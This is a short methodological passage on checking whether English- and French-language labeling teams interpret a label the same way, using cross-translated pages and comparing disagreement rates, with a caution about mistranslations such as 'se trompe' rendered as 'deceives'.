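To show whether two teams understand the label differently, they need to label some of the same pages as well as pages originally written in their own languages. For example, they could translate 100 English pages into French and 100 French pages into English, then have both teams label all 200. If members of different teams disagree much more often than members of the same team, the teams probably understand the label differently. Before drawing that conclusion, bilingual readers should check the disputed pages for translation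 errors, such as "se trompe" ("is mistaken") translated as "deceives".
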